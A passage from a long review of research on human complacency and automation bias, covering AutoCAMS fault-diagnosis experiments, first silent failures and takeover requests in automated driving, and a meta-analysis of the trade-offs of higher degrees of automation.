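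Two pilots in one cockpit don't check the automation independently. They have seen the same autopilot work on the same flights, they read the same displays, and an engine failure is likely to occupy both. Each may also assume that the other is watching. The second pilot helps most when the airline assigns them a different job, such as checking the instruments while the first deals with the fault. If the whole crew turns to the same problem, they can miss what one pilot would have missed alone, as happened over the Everglades.

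## What happens at the first failure in process-control and life-support simulators?

The crew over the Everglades never noticed that their autopilot had disengaged, but control-room operators often have an alarm to alert them to a fault. Their harder job is to work out the cause and choose the right repair. A computer that helps them do this can name the wrong cause even when the alarm works. Much of the research on such failures uses a simulator called AutoCAMS. In earlier AutoCAMS studies, between 20 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis after a run of correct ones, according to Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey in *Misuse of automation*.

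### A simulated spacecraft cabin

AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. Its five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and run by themselves until something breaks. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe the second version in detail in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

When a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, a master alarm turns red and a clock starts. The operator has to identify the cause and pick the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the repair was wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator has to keep controlling the subsystem while looking for the right one. The operator must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on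 an icon that appears about twice a minute.

An automated aid called AFIRA diagnoses faults. Its simplest form displays a diagnosis as soon as the alarm goes off. A more automated form also lists the actions to take, and the most automated form carries them out once the operator confirms the diagnosis.

Operators can check a diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds. Each fault has its own symptoms, so an operator can confirm or reject most diagnoses by opening two to four particular readings. For the most complex faults, the operator also has to try two control actions and see what happens.

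Because the computer records every click, researchers can calculate what share of the necessary readings a person opened before ordering the repair. Complacency is hard to measure because it is hard to decide how much checking is enough. The list of necessary readings partly solves this problem by defining a complete check, but it doesn't show whether a complete check is worth the effort when the aid is nearly always right. The researchers settled that question by telling participants to check every diagnosis.

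The participants in the Berlin experiments were engineering students. They spent about four hours learning to find and manage faults without the aid, and had to pass a test. They then practised with the aid. It was always right during practice, but the experimenters told them that it was not perfectly reliable, so they knew it could fail but not when.

A typical first failure begins like any other fault. The alarm turns red and the aid displays a plausible diagnosis, but the readings contradict it. For example, the diagnosis may imply that nitrogen is flowing at its standard rate when the flow is much lower. The operator already knows that something is wrong, so a mistake here is not a missed signal, unlike when participants missed a pointer on an engine gauge.

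### Wrong advice and missing advice

The aid can also fail by giving no diagnosis at all. Earlier studies compared wrong advice with missing advice, but their participants didn't expect the two errors equally, which could have explained the results. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) avoided this in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* by making each error a first failure. Participants completed several trials with a perfect aid in a simulation of environmental control. The aid then unexpectedly gave wrong advice to one group and disappeared for another. A control group never had an aid.

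Diagnosis was slower and less accurate, and workload was higher, both when the aid gave wrong advice and when it disappeared. Losing the aid mainly slowed people down and reduced their accuracy much less than wrong advice did. Wickens and colleagues attribute the harm from wrong advice to *automation bias*, the tendency to let an aid's advice replace one's own examination of the evidence, and the harm from missing advice to complacency.

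People who suddenly lost their aid may have been slow because they were out of practice rather than complacent. The control group had been diagnosing faults by hand throughout, while the aided groups had not.

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used a similar method with AutoCAMS and reported figures for both kinds of failure, wrong advice and missing advice. They tested 49 people at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. Everyone got correct advice at first, then wrong advice once, and then no advice. The master alarm always worked.

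| Average result | Correct advice | First failure (wrong advice) | Second failure (no advice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repairs as a share of all repairs ordered | 89% | 17% | 66% |
| Time the oxygen or nitrogen level was out of range | 85 seconds | 177 seconds | 130 seconds |

The 17 per cent is the average share of a person's repair orders that were correct, not the share of people who got the diagnosis right. Someone who followed the wrong advice once and then ordered the correct repair would score 50 per cent, so an average of 17 per cent means that many people ordered several wrong repairs or never found the right one in the five minutes before the trial ended.

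Wrong advice always came before missing advice, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery at the second failure was a first-failure effect. Wickens and colleagues found that wrong advice was much more harmful even when both errors were first failures, so at least part of the improvement probably came from the change in failure type. To measure the first-failure effect separately, the experimenters would have had to reverse the order for some people or give them wrong advice twice.

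Missing advice is easier to deal with than wrong advice because operators can see that it is missing and must make the diagnosis themselves. Wrong advice looks the same on the screen as the correct advice that came before it. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when it is less confident, which would give operators some of the warning they get when advice is missing.

People can also cope with losing an aid that does nearly everything. In 2002, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues compared an aid that recommended actions with one that also carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. According to Manzey and colleagues, people with the more automated aid did better after a complete failure, apparently because they had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. But that aid gave them a fixed period in which to check, while the other group could confirm a diagnosis and move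 on, so the advantage may have come from the enforced pause rather than the extra automation. Large practice effects also make the result hard to interpret.

The Berlin researchers found some evidence in the other direction when they took the aid away for a final block of faults. People who had used the most automated version did not improve at keeping oxygen in range, while the others did. But whichever of the three versions they had used, people identified about as many faults correctly without the aid as they had before using it. They evidently still knew how to diagnose a fault, so a loss of skill doesn't explain why so many of them had just accepted a wrong diagnosis.

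### Opening the right readings and still accepting the advice

That wrong diagnosis came after 18 correct ones, and 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed it. Of the 14 people who had worked by hand throughout, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault wasn't unusually hard.

The record of clicks shows that 11 of the 18 people had opened every reading they needed, while the other seven had skipped at least one. A researcher who recorded only the repair orders would probably have concluded that all 18 had neglected to check.

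The people who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading they opened. Those who accepted it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the people who accepted it kept opening the readings out of routine but didn't take in what they saw, much like people who miss an unexpected shape on a screen while counting something else.

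The times can't prove this, because people may have taken longer as a result of noticing the contradiction and stopping to examine it. Some people may also have seen the contradiction at once and chosen to believe the aid. To test this, the researchers stopped the simulation in a later experiment as soon as people had decided, and asked what they had seen. Of the five people who had opened every necessary reading and still followed the aid, four could not report the readings correctly. Three of them gave the nitrogen flow as standard, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower.

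Even these answers are uncertain, because people may have reconstructed the reading from memory to fit the decision they had just made. But few of the people who rejected the diagnosis made such mistakes, and only one person followed the aid while knowing about all the contradictory evidence. It therefore seems that people rarely chose to trust the aid over readings they knew contradicted it.

Telling people to check an aid may not be enough if checking can turn into clicking out of habit. Requiring operators to type in the nitrogen flow before ordering a repair would at least make them read it, but it might not prevent the error, because people may also learn to copy numbers without thinking.

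### Faults that set off no alarm

AutoCAMS can also produce automation misses like those in the engine-monitoring experiments. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied these misses in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), using an earlier version of the simulator with 23 engineering students. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group and none for the other. The experimenters warned both groups that the aid could fail.

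Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and met 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. When the aid missed a fault, Bahner and colleagues counted it as overlooked if the person had not responded by the time a reading went far outside its normal range.

| People who overlooked the fault | No missed faults in training | Two missed faults in training |
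|---|---|---|
| Tenth fault | 80% | 18% |
| Thirteenth fault | 22% | 18% |

For the group on the left, the tenth fault was the first one the automation failed on. Four out of five participants missed it, but only about one in five missed the next. This is the clearest evidence so far of a literal first-failure effect.

The comparison is also better than most because both groups met the tenth fault at the same point in the session, so tiredness can't explain the difference between them. People who had met missed faults in training did equally well on the tenth and thirteenth faults, which suggests that the thirteenth wasn't simply easier to spot. Performance seems to have depended on whether a person had already experienced a missed fault.

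But the groups were small. The percentages for the tenth fault correspond to 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11, so a few results seem to be missing from the group without failures in training. The Wilson intervals are about 49 to 94 per cent and 5 to 48 per cent, so the true difference could be much smaller than 62 percentage points, although it is unlikely to be zero. The experimenter also told the people who met failures in training how well they had detected faults, so they didn't have to discover the aid's weakness alone.

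More frequent checking may not explain the whole benefit. During quiet periods before the first nine faults, people who had experienced missed faults opened about 19 readings a minute, and the others opened about 14. The first group therefore checked about a third more often, but the others overlooked the tenth fault more than four times as often. People who caught that fault had not checked significantly more beforehand than people who overlooked it. Experiencing missed faults may instead have taught people what a fault looks like when no alarm sounds. The experiment had so few participants, though, that it could easily have failed to show a real link between checking and detection.

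What people learned from the missed faults didn't help them with the wrong diagnosis at the end. Everyone had met at least two missed faults by then, but about 74 per cent followed the diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. In a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, wrong diagnoses in training led people to check later diagnoses more carefully, but not to check more while the aid was reporting no fault. Sanchez's farm-vehicle drivers similarly learned to catch the kind of error they knew but overlooked the other kind.

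Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for people to distinguish between a machine's functions. An aid with an unreliable alarm may still diagnose faults well, and distrusting everything it does would waste that help. But distinguishing between functions also means that an operator can experience a first failure with each one.

The checking records from the 2008 experiment differ from those in the later Berlin experiment. In 2008, people who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it. Only about a fifth of those who followed it had opened everything they needed. The overall level of checking may explain the difference between the experiments. People in 2008 opened only about 60 per cent of the relevant readings, so many errors came from readings they hadn't opened. In the later experiment,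 people opened more than 90 per cent of the necessary readings, and the outcome depended on whether they took in what they saw. The two measures were slightly different, but the gap is large.

### Instructions to pay attention, and the effects of tiredness

If inattention causes these errors, asking people to be more attentive might prevent them. Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, varied their instructions to make participants feel more or less engaged in the task and accountable for it. After several routine faults, the diagnostic aid failed just as a new fault occurred, and a second failure soon followed. The first failure significantly impaired diagnosis and management, but there were few differences between the groups.

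This fits the other results, since many of the Berlin students followed the wrong diagnosis despite explicit warnings. A person can intend to pay attention at the start of a session and find it hard to keep doing so after an hour in which every check has shown the aid to be right.

Losing a night's sleep reduced the error more than these instructions did. The Berlin laboratory had 32 students work with AutoCAMS once during the day and once from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions before its first wrong one, which came during the day for half the students and at night for the other half. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night. The difference is statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.04), but a single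 different decision could have changed that.

The sleepy students checked more, opening 97 per cent of the necessary readings compared with 92 per cent by day, and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. They may have known they were impaired and tried to guard against mistakes, or they may have kept clicking to stay awake. But while taking this extra care, they responded more slowly to the icon and rated the work as more demanding.

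Among the students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day, those who followed it had opened fewer and fewer readings as the session went on. At the critical fault, they opened an average of 61.5 per cent of the readings they needed, while those who rejected the diagnosis opened all of them. One would expect this pattern if a run of correct diagnoses gradually makes some people careless. But the decline was an average over only seven people, and the students who rejected the diagnosis had the same faultless run and did not check less.

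Clegg and colleagues found a similar change in checking when they tested people at five in the morning, without depriving anyone of a night's sleep. The early-morning participants checked the oxygen and nitrogen systems more often before the first failure and took more diagnostic steps when the wrong advice appeared, while the afternoon participants took as many steps as they had when the advice was correct. However, the early-morning group's repairs were no more accurate.

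Differences in training may explain why extra checking helped in Berlin but not here. Clegg and colleagues gave people about an hour to learn AutoCAMS, whereas the Berlin students practised for four hours and took a test. A novice may open the right reading without knowing what it implies about a valve. If so, checking protects against a wrong diagnosis only when the operator could have made the right one unaided.

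### From the simulator to a real control room

AutoCAMS was built to mimic the demands of real supervisory work, but the participants in these experiments were students. Experience alone probably wouldn't protect professionals, since the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

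As in the earlier laboratory studies, the faultless runs were far shorter than those of real equipment. A longer run would not necessarily make the first error much more dangerous, since Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference between people who had seen 5 correct diagnoses and people who had seen 20. But both runs fitted into a single day, and a two-hour experiment can't reproduce the problem of an operator who has forgotten how to diagnose a fault by hand.

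AutoCAMS also makes checking unusually laborious, because the operator has to click on each reading to see it. An operator who can see a whole panel of instruments might notice a contradiction without looking for it. On the other hand, the readings in the Berlin experiments clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. The experimenters had chosen which diagnosis would be wrong, whereas a real aid is most likely to be wrong about an unusual fault whose symptoms resemble those of a common one. With such a fault, an operator could check every reading, understand them all and still have good reason to accept the aid's diagnosis.

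## How do drivers handle their first takeover after long reliable automated driving?

A driver whose automation stops working may have two or three seconds to respond, whereas an operator in AutoCAMS had minutes to find out that a diagnosis was wrong. Much depends on whether the car gives any warning. In an *announced takeover*, the car uses a sound, light or vibration, called a *takeover request*, to signal that the driver must take control. In a silent failure, the car stops steering or doesn't brake for an obstacle, and the driver can notice this only from the road or the car's movement.

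SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, sorts driving automation into numbered levels. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and catch whatever the car misses, so silent failures matter most. At level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, so the response to these requests matters most.

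A takeover request is a failure only in a loose sense, because the car has detected a situation it can't handle and is handing over control as designed. Drivers may therefore learn from a request that they sometimes have to take over but will be warned when they do, whereas a silent failure may teach them that the car can fail without warning.

### Takeover time and what it leaves out

Most research on announced takeovers measures *takeover time*. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, cites an international standard that defines takeover time as the time from the request to the start of manual driving. The review treats the driver's first conscious input as the start of manual driving. Many simulator experiments instead use a fixed threshold, such as turning the wheel two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. After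 a silent failure there is no request, so researchers measure from the start of the critical event.

The *time budget* is the time between the takeover request and the moment the car would hit something or reach the limit of what it can handle. *Time to collision* is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car 40 metres from a stationary lorry and travelling towards it at 20 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. The lowest value during an event shows how close the driver came to crashing.

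A short takeover time isn't necessarily good. Some drivers respond quickly but brake or swerve dangerously hard, usually when they have little time. Others start to respond but go no further. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) mentions an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake, which by the usual definition counts as taking over, but did nothing else to avoid the collision.

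As in the problem described earlier, researchers usually leave drivers who never respond out of the average takeover time. Those who study silent failures tend to avoid this by reporting how many drivers acted at all, or how many crashed.

### When the car gives no warning

*Automatisch rijden*, a lecture on automated driving by De Waard, describes a simulator experiment that he and three colleagues published in 1999. Twenty people drove on an automated highway where the car controlled its own speed and steering. In one condition, another vehicle merged in front and the automation failed to slow down. This left a gap of only 0.1 metres unless the driver took over, and half the drivers did nothing.

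With 20 drivers, the true share could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. Some of those who did nothing may also have noticed the gap and decided that the car was coping. The same people drove in an automated platoon a quarter of a second behind the car in front, about seven metres at 100 km/h. Anyone who had already done that drive had reason to think that very small gaps were normal. But the drivers rated the emergency the riskiest of all the conditions, so as a group they didn't regard it as routine.

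*The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) lists about ten other early experiments that used a single critical event, including simulator studies by Stanton and colleagues in 1997 and 2001 and a study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in 2015. Drivers in these experiments responded much later than people driving by hand, especially if another task had taken their eyes off the road. In a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed just before a curve while drivers were using an in-car display, and all of them left the road.

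Several of these researchers studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front but leaves the steering to the driver. Drivers who still steer must watch the road, so they might notice a failure sooner than drivers with nothing to do. In Young and Stanton's study, drivers rated their workload at 57 per cent when driving by hand, 44 per cent with adaptive cruise control and 12 per cent when the car also steered.

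Experiments by de Winter and colleagues show that drivers with less to do don't always respond more slowly. They ran two simulator studies, with 24 and 27 participants, most of them students. Each person drove four short sessions in a town, with different amounts of automation, and something went wrong about every three minutes. The table compares the manual sessions with those in which the car steered and controlled its speed throughout.

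| Event | By hand | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to brake for a red stop sign on the screen | 0.93 seconds | 0.87 seconds |
| Average time to brake after a pedestrian started walking towards the road | 3.74 seconds | 3.83 seconds |
| Average time to brake when the car in front braked hard | 1.53 seconds | 1.01 seconds |
| Drivers who ran a red light | 4 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

Automation made little difference to how quickly people braked for a stop sign or a pedestrian. They braked sooner for the car in front when the automation was driving, but probably because it followed at 21 metres, while people driving by hand left an average of 40 metres and could wait longer. All five collisions with that car happened with adaptive cruise control, even though those drivers were still steering.

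In the red-light failures, the car slowed to 11 km/h as it approached a junction and then switched off its automation 12 to 20 metres before the light. At that speed, drivers had roughly four to six and a half seconds to brake, which is plenty, but eight of 24 still rolled through a red light. When the automation worked properly, the car crept up to red lights at 3 km/h without quite stopping, so the failure looked much like normal operation. Several participants complained that they couldn't tell whether the automation was on. The eight drivers also faced only two such failures, whereas people driving by hand had to stop for every red light on the route.

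These students had no long faultless run before the first failure, and the researchers had told them that failures were possible. So people can miss a silent failure that looks enough like the car's normal behavior, even before they have had time to grow complacent. The results don't separate first failures from later ones, so they can't show whether the students improved.

### Crashes with eyes on the road

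The most detailed evidence on silent failures comes from real cars on a test track. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees whose jobs didn't involve developing automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a car that drove itself very reliably behind a robot-controlled lead car, mostly at 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane, leaving the driver about three seconds to avoid it. The object had also been briefly visible in a curve, 14 seconds before the driver would reach it.

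In the first of three experiments, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car could drive the whole route by itself but asked them to supervise it anyway. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared. Only one steered before the car braked by itself. The lack of supervision is alarming, but the automation didn't fail, because it did what the drivers had been told it would do.

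For the other 76 drivers, the car didn't brake for the object. They all got reminders if they looked away too much, and some also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen had read a short manual explaining that they were responsible for safety. The remaining 60 had taken a half-hour class, which included a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle.

| Preparation and reminders | Hit the garbage bag | Hit the inflatable car |
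|---|---|---|
| Manual, reminders to watch the road | 5 of 16 | Not tested |
| Class, reminders to watch the road | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Class, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed, or 28 per cent (Wilson interval about 19 to 39 per cent). Reminders led drivers to watch the road more and hold the wheel, but this didn't reliably prevent crashes. Of the nine people who crashed after reminders to hold the wheel, seven had their hands on it in the 15 seconds before impact. The groups are too small to show whether the class helped, though it didn't prevent all the crashes.

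Victor and colleagues conclude that many drivers saw the object but wrongly expected the car to handle it. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would avoid it. The five people who hit the bag after reading the manual support this conclusion well, because they kept their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds.

Among the 60 drivers who took the class, attention seems to have mattered more than the paper's subtitle, *Incorrect Prediction Despite Eyes on Threat and Hands on Wheel*, suggests. Of the 16 who crashed, 6 (about 38 per cent) looked away at least once in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who didn't crash (7 per cent). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.008). Looking away may have caused some of these crashes, or drivers who expected the car to cope may have felt free to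 look away. But the other ten drivers who crashed kept their eyes on the road during those seconds.

None of the three experiments had a group driving by hand, so they can't show how much of the 28 per cent was due to automation. Three seconds isn't long, and a few manual drivers following the same lead car might also have hit the bag. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), a newer simulator study, did make this comparison. Automation had no consistent effect on how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, but they started to respond later and came closer to a collision than when driving by hand. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard became urgent. Much as on the test track, the delay came mainly after drivers had looked.

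Victor and colleagues also tried to test for a literal first-failure effect. The 16 drivers who had read the manual faced an earlier failure after about 15 minutes, when the car slowly drifted into the next lane. Six of them (38 per cent) didn't intervene. Fifteen minutes later, five (31 per cent) hit the garbage bag. The Wilson intervals are about 18 to 61 per cent and 14 to 56 per cent, so the true rate could have fallen by half or risen. Letting a car drift on an empty track is also a different kind of error from hitting something.

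Victor and colleagues suggest that experience of one kind of conflict may not help with another, or that drivers regained their trust within 15 minutes. The design of the drift is another possible explanation. If the driver did nothing, the car steered itself back into its lane after 8 to 18 seconds. The six people who didn't intervene, who most needed to learn that the car could fail, saw it make a mistake and then correct it. They could reasonably have concluded that it would also handle the next problem.

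### The first takeover request and the second

The difference between first and later takeovers is clearer when the takeovers are announced, but it is mostly in how quickly drivers respond. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Where researchers had measured both, drivers took over about one second faster the second time than the first. This is a large improvement, since the average takeover time across all the experiments was 2.72 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in one second.

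Zhang and colleagues calculated the difference within each study before averaging, which avoids the pooling error described earlier. But the second takeover often repeated the same scenario, and a driver who has already steered around a broken-down car knows what to do when another appears in the same lane. In 2018, Gold, Happee and Bengler analyzed six experiments and also found that repetition affected takeover time, but in all six the obstacle was a pair of crashed cars blocking the driver's lane.

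Some of the extra second drivers take at the first takeover may be sensible caution. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with a larger time budget took 1.35 seconds longer to take over than drivers with a smaller one. People with time to spare use it to check the mirrors or adjust their position in the seat. The delay is harder to justify when the obstacle is only a few seconds away.

Measures of driving quality would help answer this question, but few separate the first takeover from later ones. In some scenarios of a virtual-reality study, *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), drivers chose when to take over. They drove a little slower at the second of these takeovers than at the first, then sped up again to about 23.7 metres per second, almost the same speed as the first time. Their speed control became slightly steadier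 with repetition, but their steering didn't change. Much clumsier first takeovers would probably have produced larger differences, although drivers who choose when to take over are less likely to be caught by surprise.

Given the one-second gain, the average for a first takeover is probably longer than the overall average of 2.72 seconds. In 92 of the 129 experiments, researchers tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the times came from drivers who had already taken over at least once. Researchers also usually left out drivers who never responded, and including them would not have lowered the average.

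In recent experiments, researchers often remove the first-takeover effect on purpose because it interferes with their other measurements. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study from Delft, drivers practised for ten minutes and then took over under nine combinations of traffic and distracting task. Each takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. This is a reasonable way to study traffic, but it reveals almost nothing about how drivers respond to their first takeover request in a month.

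### Practice with the controls or a changed expectation?

Drivers may take over faster the second time because they have learned the movements, such as putting down a phone, finding the pedals and steering smoothly as the automation disengages. Or they may be faster because they now know that the car can hand over control at any moment. They learn both at the first takeover, so a faster second takeover doesn't show which one made them faster.

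Training before the first takeover helps somewhat. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) compared virtual introductions to an automated car that differed in how interactive they were. People who had practised in the most lifelike version responded faster to their first takeover request, but the other groups soon caught up. Hergeth and colleagues (2017) similarly found that prior practice helped more at the first takeover than at later ones. *Familiarization tours* also cites earlier work in which performance improved quickly and levelled off after about three takeovers.

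This looks like ordinary practice, where people improve most at the beginning and those who practised beforehand have less left to gain. The advantage of the most interactive tour also fits this explanation, if people on the less interactive tours learned that takeover requests would come too. But *Familiarization tours* suggests that the training worked partly by giving people a more accurate idea of how the automation behaves, which would change their expectations as well as their skill.

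Evidence also suggests that expecting a takeover request can speed up the takeover, even without practice. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about half a second faster in the few experiments where they could anticipate the request from a schedule, the traffic or the weather. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, compared simulated failures with and without a visible cue outside the car, and found that drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner when there was a cue. A display that continuously showed how reliable the automation was seemed to help more with these failures than a request six seconds beforehand, probably because drivers could start preparing earlier.

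The half-second and full-second figures come from experiments with different time budgets, so subtracting one from the other does not show that expectation and practice contribute equally. A driver who expects a request at a particular moment also knows much more than one who has simply had a request before.

An experiment could separate the effects of practice and advance warning on drivers' first response to a takeover request. One group would practise taking over from working automation. Another would hear that the car would issue a request during the drive, but wouldn't practise. If the first group responded faster, practice would be the better explanation. A third group with neither kind of preparation would show how much each one helped.

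Lack of practice with the controls is a poor explanation for many silent failures. The drivers who took Victor and colleagues' class had held a licence for about 25 years on average, and they all knew how to steer around a garbage bag. Most of those who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act, and rehearsing the hand movements wouldn't have helped them realise it sooner. The well-established improvement from the first takeover request to the second may therefore not carry over to failures that the car doesn't announce.

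### Does a longer automated drive make the first takeover worse?

Designers of automated cars would like to know whether a driver is worse at taking over after two hours of automated driving than after five minutes. Zhang and colleagues thought the length of the drive was likely to matter, but they had to leave it out of their analysis because so many papers didn't report it.

Comparing experiments doesn't help much in judging the effect of a long automated drive. The Delft drivers in the time-budget study had at most a minute of automation before each request, de Winter and colleagues' students had about three minutes between events, and Victor and colleagues' test-track drivers had half an hour. A third of the students ran a red light and 28 per cent of the test-track drivers crashed, but the failures were so different that the similarity between these figures means very little. The students'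 results do show that people can fail without a long drive.

Drivers who do worse after a long drive may simply be tired. Three of the 30 people in Victor and colleagues' first experiment reported extreme sleepiness during half an hour of automated driving. In a handful of experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers whose eyes had been closed took about 1.2 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers with nothing else to do. A sleepy driver and a confident one might respond equally late, but waking the driver would help only the sleepy one. Researchers could separate the two effects with a manual comparison group like the one described earlier.

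### Evidence from public roads

Almost all of these experiments took place in simulators. Only five of the 129 that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. Drivers may take over faster on real roads, because a crash could injure them, or more slowly, because they aren't waiting for an experimenter to surprise them.

The published version of *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026) includes figures from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. These figures don't prove that drivers do better on real roads, because the drivers may have been trained testers who expected the car to need help, unlike a customer facing a first takeover request. The averages also don't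 separate first takeovers from later ones.

*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (2022) followed drivers through four takeover requests on public roads in a single day. How much they looked at the road during and after each takeover did not change significantly with repetition. While the car was driving, they looked at the road slightly more before the first request than before later ones, but drivers varied so much that this difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the first request made drivers slightly less watchful. That would be reasonable once they had learned that the car gives a warning, but it would also leave them less prepared for a failure without one.

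Many owners of partly automated cars take over so often that they rarely experience a long faultless run. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot or the test version of its Full Self-Driving system, both of which require constant supervision. They described switching the system off before it could make a mistake, or because it braked for no reason, steered erratically or faced bad weather. Nordhoff recruited them through online forums and owners' groups, so they probably knew more about the system's weaknesses than most drivers. They were well practiced with the controls and expected failures in particular places. Sanchez's participants had also learned where to expect errors, but nearly all missed the first error of a new kind.

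A takeover request also doesn't always give the driver useful warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations that their steering couldn't handle. On average, one issued its request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. The fastest group average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis was 0.69 seconds. A driver who waited for either car's request would almost certainly have left the lane before touching the wheel.

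## Do more automation or earlier experience of failures change the odds of a miss?

A car that steers and brakes leaves its driver less to do than one that only keeps its distance from the car in front. If having little to do makes people miss failures, drivers of the first car should miss more of them. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, defends a broader claim that the more of a task automation does, the more it helps while it works and the more it hurts when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder.

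Wickens gives several reasons for the harm. People with more automation look less at the process, so they may not notice that something has gone wrong. They also understand it less, partly because people remember their own actions better than events they only watched. Over the years they lose their skill at doing the job by hand. Only the first reason explains a miss in the strict sense, since a person can notice a failure at once and still handle it badly.

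Wickens adds that people respond worst to the first failure because they don't expect it. This is a separate claim, because more automation could make every failure harder to handle without making the first worse than the tenth.

### Ranks from 18 experiments

The main evidence for the trade-off is a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by how much the automation did, with manual work at the bottom, and then by how well people performed. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank.

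The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare how the conditions in each experiment ranked by degree of automation and by performance. For example, an experiment might include three conditions, which form three pairs: manual work, an aid that diagnoses faults, and an aid that also repairs them. Tau is +1 if people do better with more automation in all three pairs, and −1 if they do worse in all three. If they do better in two and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. The researchers averaged these values across experiments.

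| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |
| Situation awareness (how well people knew what was going on) | 11 | −0.294 |

The benefit is well supported, but the evidence for the harm is weaker. Five of the nine experiments in the second row found worse performance with more automation, three found essentially no relation, and one found a modest improvement. The average is significant on the one-sided test the researchers used (p = 0.03), but a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Ranks also ignore effect size, so a significant fall from 95 to 90 per cent counts as much as a fall from 95 to 20.

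The figure of −0.337 measures how well people did the task themselves after the automation broke down completely, so it also doesn't measure first-failure detection. Onnasch and colleagues instead counted missed failures and cases where people followed wrong advice under situation awareness, reasoning that anyone who made either error hadn't realised the automation was wrong. The situation awareness average also includes questionnaires and tests of what people knew about the task, so it doesn't isolate misses either.

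The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that crossed the boundary between analysing information and selecting actions, with averages of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual control. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay aware of a system's state when they have to choose what to do. They recommend leaving operators some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a poor return to manual control would be a serious concern.

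This is sensible advice, but the evidence seems a narrow basis for a general rule about where to stop automating. The −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six experiments, with values of −0.816 and −1. Both used AutoCAMS, the simulated spacecraft cabin, and in one of them, described earlier, the harm was to people's control of the oxygen level, not to their diagnoses.

### A robotic arm and highlighted aircraft

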